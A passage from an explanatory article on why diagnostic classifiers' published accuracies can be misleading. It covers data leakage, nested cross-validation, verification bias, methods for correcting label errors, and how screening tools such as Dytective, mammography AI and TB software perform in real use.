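The published counts suggest that the training and test sets were even less separate. In all five splits, the training set contains exactly 283 pieces from healthy participants and 261 from patients, and the test set contains 121 and 112. But the recordings lasted between 6 and 16 seconds and yielded different numbers of pieces, so randomly dividing the recordings five times should have produced different totals each time. Dividing the 777 pieces 70 to 30 within each group gives exactly the published totals. If the team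 did that, the classifier was tested on pieces of the same held vowels it had learned from.

Under either kind of split, a classifier can score well by recognising 16 voices. The second-best classifier, which was 94.9% accurate, labels each piece from the nine most similar pieces in the training data, many of which will come from the same speaker. Rashidi and colleagues state that they did not split by participant, and they call the results preliminary.

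*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tested this mechanism on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from people with and without major depression. The AUC was 0.9996 when the researchers split the data by segment and 0.939 when they split it by person. They then trained a classifier only to tell the individuals apart, without giving it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of each person it recognised. This gave an AUC of 1.000. The recordings still seem to contain signs of depression, since the AUC was high even with a split by person, but recognising individuals is enough to explain the near-perfect score. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* reports 84.7% accuracy on Parkinson's voice data split by person, and notes that splits by recording often give more than 95%.

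Splitting by person would not have fixed every problem in the voice pilot. The patients were on average 15 years older than the controls, and half of the patients were women, compared with a quarter of the controls. Rashidi and colleagues trained a model on age and sex alone, leaving out one participant at a time, and it classified 12 of the 16 people correctly, with an AUC of 0.844. Voices change with age, so a classifier can infer a person's age from their voice without being given it. The age difference between patients and controls is present in every fold, like the language column in the Dytective data. The controls' health was also self-reported.

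The Dytective study avoids leakage between recordings because each participant contributes a single row of data.

### Choosing inputs and thresholds without looking at the test fold

A team can also leak information by using the whole dataset to make choices before cross-validation starts. Suppose that 100 people, half of them with a condition, each have 1,000 yes-or-no measurements decided by coin toss. By luck, the best of the 1,000 will match the labels of about 66 people. If a team picks that measurement using all 100 people and then cross-validates it, the average score will be about 66%, although the measurement can't predict the condition. If the team instead picks a measurement in each round using only the training folds, the average score on the held-out people will be about 50%, which is the true accuracy.

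The same applies to every step that uses the data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, recommends using only training data to select inputs, rescale them, fill in missing values and resample to balance the groups. Rashidi and colleagues followed this rule for selecting inputs, although their splits let the same voices appear in both training and test data. The 2016 Dytective score is open to the same doubt because it rose after the team selected the best inputs.

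Nested cross-validation builds the rule into the procedure with two loops:

1. The outer loop sets one fold aside.
2. An inner cross-validation, within the remaining folds only, tries out the candidate inputs, settings and thresholds.
3. The team retrains the winning combination on all the remaining folds and tests it once on the fold set aside.
4. The outer loop moves to the next fold and repeats the whole selection.

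The result estimates how well the entire procedure works, including the selection. The selected settings may differ between rounds, and frequent changes suggest that the choice is mostly luck. Sudha and Murali's procedure selected six different rival classifiers across ten splits.

The 2020 Dytective study apparently chose its 24% voting threshold from the same cross-validated verdicts that it then reported. That probably inflated the result very little, because the team adjusted only one number using data from 3,644 people, and the threshold does not affect the AUC. Searching 1,320 configurations carries a greater risk of inflating the result. Nested cross-validation addresses that risk, but it does not correct label errors, because the inner loop selects the configuration that agrees best with the labels. In the example of the two dyslexia classifiers, it would choose B.

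### How uncertain the estimate is

Papers often calculate the margin of error for a cross-validated score as if each person's result were independent of the others, even though each person also helps to train the models that classify the others. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 people with 1,000 measurements each, only four of which were related to the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. Earlier work had proved that a single cross-validation run cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance, so no formula can fully correct the intervals from one run.

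Bates and colleagues' remedy repeats cross-validation within many subsets of the data to measure how far the estimates stray. They call this nested cross-validation too, but it is meant to get the width of the interval right, not to choose settings. Many other methods have been proposed, and Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on 19 prediction problems in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*.

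O'Connell and Speiser separate the variance of a cross-validation estimate into a part that comes from the random assignment to folds and a part that comes from which people were sampled. Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles averages away only the first part. A hundred shuffles of the 16 voices would still test the classifier on only 16 people. Even if it got all 16 right in a proper split by person, the 95% interval for its accuracy would extend down to 79%.

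In the 2020 Dytective study this uncertainty is modest. With 392 cases, the simple calculation gives a margin of about four points on either side of the 80.6% sensitivity, or a little more after allowing for the dependence between folds. In the earlier scenario, in which 5% of the controls had undiagnosed dyslexia and the forest flagged 40% of them, true sensitivity was 68.6%, 12 points lower and well outside that margin. Recruiting ten times as many participants in the same way would cut the margin to just over one point but leave the 12-point error unchanged.

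## How can the bias be estimated and corrected?

Cross-validation cannot measure the bias because it scores the classifier against the same faulty labels. True accuracy is not identifiable from the classifier's predictions and the labels alone, meaning that more than one value could have produced them. Determining the size of the bias therefore requires new data or a further assumption.

In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles and counted 51 methods for studies in which some people never get the reference standard, plus seven that correct for a reference standard with known error rates. They noted that clinical researchers had used few of these methods, perhaps because they are complicated. Stahlmann and colleagues found 46 articles that earlier reviews had not covered. The methods rest on a much smaller number of ideas,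 which differ mainly in how much new evidence they need. These ideas are presented below in rough order, starting with those that need the most.

### Examining a sample of the controls

The most direct method is to test controls for the condition, and a sample is enough. For the 3,252 controls in the 2020 Dytective study, a specialist could assess separate random samples of those the random forest flagged and those it did not, and the team could scale each result up to the group it came from. Begg and Greenes published this kind of correction in 1983.

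Suppose, hypothetically, that a specialist examines 300 controls and finds the following:

| Controls | Total | Examined | Have dyslexia | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 100 | 20 | 137 |
| Not flagged | 2,568 | 200 | 2 | 26 |

The forest would then have flagged 316 + 137 = 453 people with dyslexia, so its precision would be about 45% instead of the measured 31.6%. The study would contain 392 + 137 + 26 = 555 people with dyslexia, so sensitivity would be 453/555, or about 82%. Specificity would rise from 79.0% to 82.3%.

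The results from the 300 examined controls must be scaled up to represent all the controls. Pooling them unscaled with the 392 diagnosed cases would give a precision of 81%, because the pool would include every diagnosed case but fewer than a tenth of the controls.

About nine tenths of the variance in the sensitivity estimate comes from the unflagged sample. Each of the two cases found among the 200 unflagged controls represents about 13 children, while each of the 20 cases found in the flagged sample of 100 represents about seven. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 200 is 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to between 3 and 92 missed children and a sensitivity of 73% to 85%. Across the interval for 20 out of 100, sensitivity varies only from 80% to 84%. Examining 800 unflagged controls instead of 200 would cut the margin of error for sensitivity from about 5.5 points to a little over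 three. Precision does not depend on the unflagged controls, and its interval is 40% to 52%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed that the corrected sensitivity can change greatly when it depends on a few missed cases. In their example, a scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Of the flagged patients, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with a clear scan, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91%, while applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives 57%. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none.

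They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors examined 10%, mostly those with high scores. The test's true AUC was 0.75. The corrected AUC was right on average, but the middle 95% of results ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate this uncertainty, resamples the study's own data. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, because a dataset with too few missed cases produces resamples that also have too few.

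The method assumes that the people examined are typical of the group they represent. Random selection ensures this only if everyone selected takes part. If ten of the 200 unflagged children stayed away and all ten had dyslexia, the true sensitivity would be about 66%, and nobody could tell from the results of the other 190. Stahlmann and colleagues stress that researchers cannot work out from the data why results are missing.

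*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) used the method to evaluate screening by nurses in Uganda. The nurses screened 11,198 schoolchildren with handheld ultrasound for rheumatic heart disease, damage to the heart valves that follows rheumatic fever. All 522 children who screened positive and a random 3,301 of those who screened negative had a full examination the same day. After the team excluded children with other heart conditions, the examinations confirmed 98 cases among the positives and 24 among the negatives.

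Sensitivity was 80.3% when calculated from only the examined children. Correcting for the unexamined children lowered it to 60.0%, with an interval from 46.6% to 73.5%, and raised specificity from 89.0% to 96.3%. Precision stayed at 19.5%, as it should when every positive is examined. The interval for sensitivity is 27 points wide, even with more than 3,000 negatives examined, because it depends on 24 missed cases.

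The team used multiple imputation, in which a model fills in a plausible diagnosis for each unexamined child, repeats this many times and averages the results. The model allowed for age, which mattered because the sampled negatives were on average more than a year older than the unexamined children. This method gave 60%, whereas simple scaling would have given 56%.

The examinations must also be accurate. When Rwebembera and colleagues replaced the expert panel's verdicts with a single expert's, the number of confirmed cases rose from 122 to 151 and the corrected sensitivity fell to 55.6%. Scaling up corrects for gaps in who was examined, but not for disagreement between examiners. To find mistaken diagnoses in the Dytective study, a team would also have to re-examine a sample of the 392 cases, ideally with more than one specialist.

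### Working back from known label errors

A team that already knows how often its labels are wrong can estimate a classifier's true accuracy without re-examining anyone, provided the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors. It does this by solving the formulas for measured accuracy for the true accuracy. Gart and Buck published such a correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. Sherwin rederived the formulas and matched the results to theirs.

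Suppose that a dataset has *N* people, *L* of whom have a positive label, and that the classifier flags *F* people, *A* of whom have a positive label. Then

true sensitivity = (*A* − (1 − *SpL*) × *F*) / (*L* − (1 − *SpL*) × *N*).

Among flagged people, the label is positive for a share *SeL* of those with the condition and a share 1 − *SpL* of those without it. Subtracting (1 − *SpL*) × *F* from the number of flagged people with a positive label leaves the number of flagged people with the condition, multiplied by (*SeL* + *SpL* − 1). The corresponding subtraction in the denominator leaves the total number of people with the condition, multiplied by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the correction depends on the labels' specificity but not their sensitivity.

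In the 10,000-person example, *A* is 855, *F* is 1,800 and *L* is 1,350. The measured sensitivity is 63.3%, and the true value is 90%. The correction gives different answers depending on what the team believes about its labels:

| Assumed label specificity | Calculation | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 855 / 1,350 | 63.3% |
| 97% | 801 / 1,050 | 76.3% |
| 95% (correct) | 765 / 850 | 90.0% |
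| 94% | 747 / 750 | 99.6% |
| 93% | 729 / 650 | 112.2% |

With the correct specificity, the formula gives the true value exactly. If the assumed specificity is off by two points, the answer shifts by 14 points in one direction or exceeds 100% in the other. The impossible answer proves that the labels cannot be only 93% specific if errors are independent, but the answer of 76.3% is more likely to mislead because it looks reasonable.

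Corrected specificity depends on the labels' sensitivity instead, but only slightly when the condition is rare. In the same example, assuming a label sensitivity of 80%, 90% or 100% gives a corrected specificity of 91.2%, 90% or 89.1%, respectively.

The Dytective figures depend just as much on the assumed rate of labeling errors. If 1% of the participants without dyslexia had been wrongly diagnosed with it, and these mistakes were independent of the random forest's, the forest's true sensitivity would be 86.1%. At 2% it would be 92.8%, and at 3% it would be 101%, which is impossible.

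Few teams know their labels' specificity to within a percentage point. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) describes an apparent vicious circle, in which measuring the error of one reference standard requires a better one, whose error must also be measured. Autopsies, patients' responses to treatment, or invasive tests that are unsuitable for routine use can sometimes break the circle, but dyslexia has no equivalent of an autopsy. An error rate from another study may not apply, because clinics may use different cut-offs.

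The correction's other weak point is its assumption that the classifier's errors are independent of the labels' errors. The classifier in the earlier table of overlapping errors has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. With the moderate correlation that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated in 2021, its measured sensitivity is 82.4% and its measured specificity 84.8%. Given the labels' exact error rates, the correction turns these into 101% and 89%. Both corrected figures are further from the truth than the uncorrected ones, because the overlap had already offset the accuracy lost to label errors and the formula adds that accuracy again.

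In medical AI, the reference standard is often a reading of the same image the classifier saw. According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, 34 of 44 dental AI studies either used such a reading or did not report their reference standard.

### Estimating the errors from a second test

Latent class models estimate the error rates of the labels and the classifier together, treating whether each person truly has the condition as unobserved. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if researchers give both to two populations where the condition is not equally common.

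Their argument relies on counting independent numbers and unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests sort a population into four groups: positive on both, negative on both, positive on only the first, and positive on only the second. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers. The unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population.

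| Design | Numbers observed | Unknowns | Can the equations be solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | No |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 | Yes, with six numbers left to check the fit |

The equations also have a second solution in which "dyslexia" and "no dyslexia" are swapped, but researchers can discard it by assuming that each test does better than chance.

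The counts hold only if the two tests make independent errors and each is equally accurate in both populations. Allowing the errors to be correlated adds at least one unknown for people with the condition and one for people without it. Two tests in two populations would then have eight unknowns but only six observed numbers.

Suppose a team ignores the correlation between the errors of two language tests. Each test detects 80% of children with dyslexia and correctly clears 90% of the others. If the errors were independent, both tests would miss 4% of children with dyslexia, but they both miss 10%, because slow but accurate readers do well on both. The team gives the tests in a school where 10% of pupils have dyslexia and in a clinic where 50% do, then solves the six equations. The solution gives both tests a sensitivity of 88.6% and puts the prevalences at 8.9% and 44.5%. It reproduces all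 the observed shares exactly, but it counts the children whom both tests miss as healthy, which makes the tests look better and dyslexia look rarer.

Extra tests make it possible to check a model's fit, but the check is of limited help. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that models with different assumptions about correlated errors can be almost impossible to tell apart from the data, yet give different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reports the same problem. Bayesian versions add outside information, such as an expert's estimate of one test's specificity. This can make it possible to estimate a model that the data alone can't determine, but in a small study the results may largely repeat what the expert believed.

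The requirement of equal accuracy is also hard to meet in dyslexia screening. Children at a clinic tend to have more severe difficulties than undiagnosed pupils, and more of them have had lessons that change how they play. The age groups in the Dytective study would not work as the two populations either, because professional diagnosis probably misses dyslexia more often in the youngest children.

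Even a well-fitting model only describes what the tests have in common. If the tests are a spelling game and a vocabulary test, the latent class might be children with little schooling in Spanish. Clinicians would still have to establish that the class corresponds to dyslexia.

### Using the share of hidden cases

For data in which every positive label is right and some cases are hidden among the controls, a team can correct precision and specificity with a single extra number: β, the share of controls who have the condition. The simplest version assumes that the hidden cases resemble the diagnosed ones, so the classifier flags both at the same rate. Measured sensitivity is then correct. The team calculates how many hidden cases the classifier must have flagged and moves them from the false alarms to the successes. For the 2020 Dytective study this gives:

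| Hidden cases among the controls | Precision | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.6% | 79.0% | 0.873 |
| 2% | 36.8% | 80.2% | 0.881 |
| 5% | 44.7% | 82.1% | 0.893 |
| 10% | 57.8% | 85.6% | 0.914 |

The verdicts alone give little evidence about which row is right. The forest flagged 80.6% of diagnosed cases and 21.0% of controls, so hidden cases who play like diagnosed ones can make up at most 21.0 / 80.6 = 26% of the controls. At that limit, every flagged control would be a hidden case, so precision would be 100%.

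A stricter threshold can lower the limit. If the forest still flagged 20% of the diagnosed cases at some higher threshold, but only 1% of the controls, hidden cases could be at most 5% of the controls. This is only an upper limit, because healthy children who happen to play badly can score the same as hidden cases. To choose a value below the limit, the team needs an outside estimate of prevalence. A national figure would not be enough, since the study accepted only controls with clean school records.

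The correction also fails when hidden cases are milder than diagnosed ones. In the earlier scenario with 5% hidden cases, of which the forest flagged only 40%, true precision was 38.1% and true sensitivity 68.6%. A team that knew the 5% figure but assumed hidden cases resembled diagnosed ones would report 44.7% and 80.6%. The correction would turn an underestimate of precision into an overestimate and leave sensitivity as overstated as before.

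### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

When a team can't justify a single value for the label error rate, it can calculate the result for several values. This is called a sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 study of commercial software that looks for strokes on head scans, shows how such an analysis can help and how it can mislead. The software flagged 119 of the 201 scans labelled as showing a stroke, a sensitivity of 59.2%, and two of the 1,218 other scans.

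The team recalculated these results for labels with a sensitivity of 95%, 97% or 99% and a specificity of 97%, 99% or 99.9%, using the formulas for independent errors. The formulas give the software a true sensitivity of 59.6% with the most specific labels and 72.8% with the least specific. But for label sensitivities of 95% and 97%, they give a negative number of false alarms, which is impossible. If the doctors had missed 5% of strokes independently of the software, about six of the 121 flagged scans would be labeled "no stroke", but only two are.

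The team also drew 50,000 random pairs of label error rates, centred on a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 98%, and discarded every draw that gave negative counts. Avoiding negative counts requires a label sensitivity above 98.3%, so almost all the draws must be discarded. Either the labels are much better than the team assumed, or the software and the doctors tend to miss the same strokes. The second explanation is plausible because early strokes may not show on this kind of scan. The remaining draws would still give a neat range for sensitivity, so the study treats the proportion kept as a separate finding.

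Obradović's method gives a range for the classifier's performance without assuming that its errors are independent of the labels' errors. The range covers the best and worst performance possible under any overlap of the two, given the labels' error rates. It can be worked out by hand for the 10,000-person example. The classifier flagged 855 people with positive labels, and the labels are wrong for 450 healthy people and 100 people with the condition.

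- At worst, all 450 healthy people with a positive label are among the 855, and the classifier missed all 100 cases with a healthy label. It then found 405 of 1,000 cases, a sensitivity of 40.5%.
- At best, all 855 have the condition and the classifier flagged the 100 cases as well. It then found 955 of 1,000, or 95.5%.

This range contains both the true 90% and the measured 63.3%. Specificity lies between 84.5% and 90.6%. Narrowing either range requires another assumption. If the team knows only that label specificity is between 93% and 97%, the range for sensitivity widens to between 27% and 100%. The method no longer produces an estimate of 112%, but the data leave sensitivity largely undetermined.

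An assumption about the overlap narrows the range. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when a label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. This assumption suits tests that depend on the same swab or image. In the example, it would lower the upper limit from 95.5% to 68.0%, but the classifier does not have this tendency, so the narrower range would exclude the true value.

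The ranges are much narrower when nearly all positive labels are right. Obradović examined BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test scored against the laboratory PCR test. In the final results of its approval study, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of infections, measured against PCR. If PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the true share missed is between 20% and 23.9%. The rapid test was rarely positive when PCR was negative, so it cannot have caught many of the infections that PCR missed. Its sensitivity would then be between 76.1% and 80%, at or below the 80% minimum that the US regulator had asked for.

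Dytective's range is wider. If all 392 diagnoses are right and 5% of the controls have dyslexia, sensitivity is between 57% and 86%, and precision is between 31.6% and 47.9%. The hypothetical 300 examinations would narrow sensitivity to roughly 73% to 85%, and the team would not have to guess the 5%.

### Letting a model look for wrong labels

Software can also search a dataset for labels that look wrong, without new evidence about any person. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach. A team trains a model on the noisy data, gives each example a trust score based on how the model treats its label, and then removes, changes or rechecks the labels with the lowest scores. Cleanlab, a widely used tool, trains many models on different subsets of the data and scores each person's label by averaging the confidence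 in it among the models not trained on that person's data.

These scores work poorly for rare conditions. Because a model sees few examples of the rare class, it tends to be underconfident about them, so correct labels in that class look suspicious. Chibane and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the examples and each class contains five wrong labels. The ten labels rated least trustworthy all came from the rare class.

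Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. After calibration, the ten least trusted examples came from both classes. Calibration also improved detection across 19 datasets of tables and texts. That benchmark had error-free validation and test labels, which most screening teams lack, but the gains persisted in tests with noisy annotations.

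Calibrating the model does not make its disagreement with a label strong evidence about a person. In the Dytective data, the forest flags 684 controls, all labeled "no dyslexia". If 5% of the controls have dyslexia and the forest flags 80% of them, about 130 of those 684 labels are wrong, and the forest is wrong about the other 554 (81%). Disagreement is also weak evidence for the 76 diagnosed children the forest did not flag, since some of them may have altered symptoms and correct labels. A detector that treated their labels as errors would remove the cases that are hard to find.

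The forest was also trained on the labels it is supposed to check, so it gives high trust scores to the wrong labels of any children whom schools consistently overlook. If a team changed its test labels to match the forest's predictions, relabelling all 684 flagged controls and all 76 unflagged cases, the forest's measured accuracy would be perfect even if every new label were wrong.

Gutierrez and Papa (2026), in *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)*, try to avoid part of this problem by training only on people on whom two imperfect measures agree. If each measure is wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent, only 3% of the agreed labels are wrong. Five kinds of classifier are trained on these cases, then vote on the cases where the measures disagree. Gutierrez and Papa tested this on 569 breast tumours with known diagnoses, using two copies of the labels, each with 15% changed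 at random. Accuracy against the true diagnoses rose from 85% to 97%, and the method beat Cleanlab at every noise level they tried.

The simulation guaranteed independent errors, but results from real patients are much harder to interpret. Gutierrez and Papa compared a new measure of breathing effort with a nurse's rating scale for breathlessness, using 281 paired observations from 45 patients on ventilators. After the vote, the new measure's accuracy rose from 81% to 86% and its specificity from 88% to 94%, while its sensitivity stayed at 59%.

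The whole gain came from 14 observations in which the new measure had indicated breathlessness and the scale had not. The committee agreed with the scale, and Gutierrez and Papa explain that the new measure had probably overestimated the patients' effort. If so, the new measure was wrong all 14 times, yet the revised table counts these observations as correct negatives. The 94% therefore includes the committee's corrections to the measure's results. The committee also relied on the ventilator's pressure and flow readings, from which the new measure is calculated, so its votes were not an independent check. Gutierrez and Papa present the method as a sensitivity analysis that should accompany the original result, not replace it.

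Their design resembles discrepancy analysis, in which a further test settles only the cases where a new test and the reference standard disagree, as in the re-reading of the Chinese retinal photographs. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise against discrepancy analysis because it gives biased estimates, and Stahlmann and colleagues agree. Modified versions also apply the further test to a sample of the cases where the two agree, which makes them similar to the method of Begg and Greenes.

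Automatic detection of label errors has worked better for training classifiers than for evaluating them, and it has limits in training too. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for learning from noisy labels on seven sets of medical images. Performance dropped substantially when noise was heavy or came from real annotators. Methods that select apparently clean examples usually require the error rate in advance and still mishandle difficult cases. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 studies. About a third of them tested their methods by adding artificial errors to the labels, and such errors are easier to find than systematic ones.

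Trust scores can still reduce the number of re-examinations needed. A team could send the specialist a large share of the controls with the lowest trust scores and a small random share of the others, then weight each result to account for that person's chance of selection. The scores would only guide the choice of whom to re-examine, and the specialist would make the diagnoses.

### Which method addresses which fault

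None of these methods corrects for altered symptoms, where the labels are usually right and the remedy is a separate recall for treated and untreated cases. The methods divide the other two faults as follows:

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Fault addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a sample | Full examinations of several hundred people, including many the classifier did not flag | Those examined are typical of their group, and the examination is right | Unverified negatives; inconsistent ground truth if several experts also re-examine cases |
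| Working back from label errors | The labels' sensitivity and specificity, from another source | Independent errors, and error rates that carry over to this dataset | Both |
| Latent class model | A second test in two populations, or at least three tests in one | Independent or correctly modelled errors; equal accuracy across populations | Both |
| Correction for hidden cases | The share of controls who have the condition | Hidden cases resemble diagnosed ones | Unverified negatives |
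| Range of possible values | A plausible range for the label errors | None about how errors overlap | Both, without a single answer |
| Automatic detection | Nothing beyond the dataset | Wrong labels look unusual to the model | Isolated slips, but not shared or systematic errors |

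## Do measured accuracies hold up in real use?

A published accuracy describes people whom researchers recruited, tested under their own rules and labelled. After release, unselected people use the classifier on whatever equipment they have, and usually nobody examines most of them. Its performance can then differ from the published figures for several reasons. The study's labels may have been wrong. The condition may be more or less common among users. Users with the condition may have milder forms, or users without it may have more symptoms that resemble it, which epidemiologists call a spectrum effect. Users may also have different devices or take the test differently.

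### Half of Dytective's users

The forest in the 2020 Dytective study flagged 27% of the participants. The public version of the test, as Rello and colleagues report, flags 51% of the people who take it. To turn that figure into a number of people with dyslexia, one can use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The share of people whom a test flags is

share flagged = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*),

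where *p* is the prevalence among those tested. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

*p* = (share flagged − (1 − *Sp*)) / (*Se* − (1 − *Sp*)).

With the study's sensitivity of 80.6% and specificity of 79.0%, the test would flag 21.0% of a group in which nobody had dyslexia and 80.6% of a group in which everybody did. The observed rate of 51% is about halfway between the two, so an estimated 50% of the users have dyslexia (30.0 / 59.6), and the precision is about 80%.

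Rello and colleagues interpret the 51% differently. They multiply it by the 20% of the population whom they assume to have learning problems and expect to take the test, which gives a dyslexia prevalence of 10.2%. Since about 10% of people are thought to have dyslexia, they conclude that their assumption was realistic. (The paper also describes the assumption as 20% of test takers having dyslexia, which must be a slip, since the test would then flag only 33% of them.) Their calculation counts every flagged user as dyslexic, but this causes little error here because false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel when half of the test takers have dyslexia. The agreement with 10% is weak support, however, because the same multiplication would have given 7.7% if they had assumed that 15% of people have learning problems, and 12.8% if they had assumed 25%.

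Both readings depend on the study's accuracy carrying over to the public, and the paper reports no examinations of public users. The accuracy may not carry over, because the study's controls had clean school records, while families who look for a dyslexia test online are usually worried. Many users without dyslexia may have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or another language disorder, and Rello and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot tell these apart from dyslexia. Part of the forest's accuracy may also reflect how the team recruited children, as the 2026 re-analysis suggested, and public users do not come through the same channels. A supervisor also made sure that each child in the study worked for 15 minutes without help, whereas a parent may help at home.

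The next table shows what the same 51% would mean under other assumptions:

| Accuracy among public users | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users with dyslexia | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured in the main study | 80.6% | 79.0% | 50% | 80% |
| As in the earlier scenario with mild hidden cases among the controls | 68.6% | 80.0% | 64% | 86% |
| Specificity lower because users have other difficulties | 80.6% | 60.0% | 27% | 43% |
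| As in the tablet test, ages 9–11 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 49% | 73% |
| As in the tablet test, ages 7–8 | 72.2% | 50.3% | 6% | 8% |

The last row comes from the team's own data. The paper lists 64.6% as the recall for children of 7 and 8 without dyslexia, but its accuracy of 61.2%, the average of the two recalls, fits only if that column and the one beside it have swapped headings. The specificity is then 50.3%, so the tablet version flagged about half of the youngest children who had no diagnosis. In a group of such children, the test would flag about 51% even if hardly any had dyslexia. The public users are of all ages, so the true share with dyslexia is probably far from that extreme, but it can't be worked out from the flagged share alone. Specialists would have to examine a random sample of users, including some whom the test had cleared.

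### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves a different trace, and a study can isolate it by holding the others still:

| Cause | What changes | Evidence that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | Measured figures, while the classifier's verdicts stay the same | Better labels or longer follow-up for the same people |
| Prevalence | Precision | A recalculation with the new prevalence, which should reproduce the new precision |
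| Spectrum | Sensitivity if the cases differ, specificity if the healthy people do | Scores within groups of equal severity or equal symptoms |
| Device or conduct | The scores that the classifier gives, and so the effect of its threshold | The same people tested on both devices or under both conditions |

A change in prevalence is the easiest to adjust for, because the formula in the first section gives the new precision. But prevalence rarely changes alone. A clinic where the condition is common usually also sees more severe cases than a school does, so sensitivity and specificity change too.

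### Three definitions of a missed cancer

Breast screening allows a clean test of label error because programmes invite the same women back. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on the X-rays of 115,973 women screened by five British services, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and checked each woman's outcomes over the next 39 months. Radiologists had found 876 cancers at the original screening. Another 336 were found between screening rounds (interval cancers), and 789 were found at the next round about three years later.

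The software's verdicts on the original images never changed, yet its sensitivity depends heavily on which of these cancers count:

| Cancers counted | Number | Flagged by the software | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| The same, plus interval cancers | 1,212 | 884 | 72.9% |
| The same, plus cancers found at the next round | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

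The paper gives the first and last percentages. The middle row follows from its finding that the software flagged 25% of the interval cancers. Specificity was 94% under the first and last definitions. As with the autism checklist in Philadelphia, follow-up found missed cases among a very large number of healthy labels.

The first row also overstates the radiologists' accuracy. Their joint decision would have a sensitivity of 100%, since a cancer counts only if they found it. With the full follow-up, their sensitivity is below 50%. The comparison between software and radiologists is therefore fairer in the last row, where the software has a higher sensitivity than the first radiologist (54.1% against 43.7%) and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%).

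It is harder to say whether 54.1% is the software's true sensitivity. Some of the cancers found in the next round may not have existed three years earlier, and no test could have found those. Correct flags may also have been partly luck, since the software marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged and the precise lesion in 58%. A developer who wants to know how well the software reads an image would choose a figure between those in the second and third rows. A woman who wants to know whether a clear result protects her for three years would use the second row.

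The definition also explains most of the gap between this study and a large Swedish trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening in which software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. They counted cancers that surfaced within about two years as misses, but not those found at the next round. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and 80.5% with the software, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. By the same definition, the British radiologists found 876 of 1,212 cancers, or 72.3%.

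Because women were assigned to the procedures at random, hidden cancers, machines and case mix should be alike in both groups and cannot explain the difference of almost seven points in sensitivity. The trial is the best evidence here that software can help in routine use, but it tested radiologists working with the software, so it does not give the accuracy of the software alone. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. This met the trial's test that the new procedure was not much worse, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.41). The higher sensitivity therefore comes more from extra cancers found at screening than from a proven fall in the number missed.

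### Programmes that do not follow up the negatives

Most screening programmes have no equivalent of the 39 months. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people in Uganda who were screened for tuberculosis by chest X-ray at tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs. Software gave each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. For most of the study, health workers asked for a sputum sample only from people who scored at least 0.1, and 83% scored below that.

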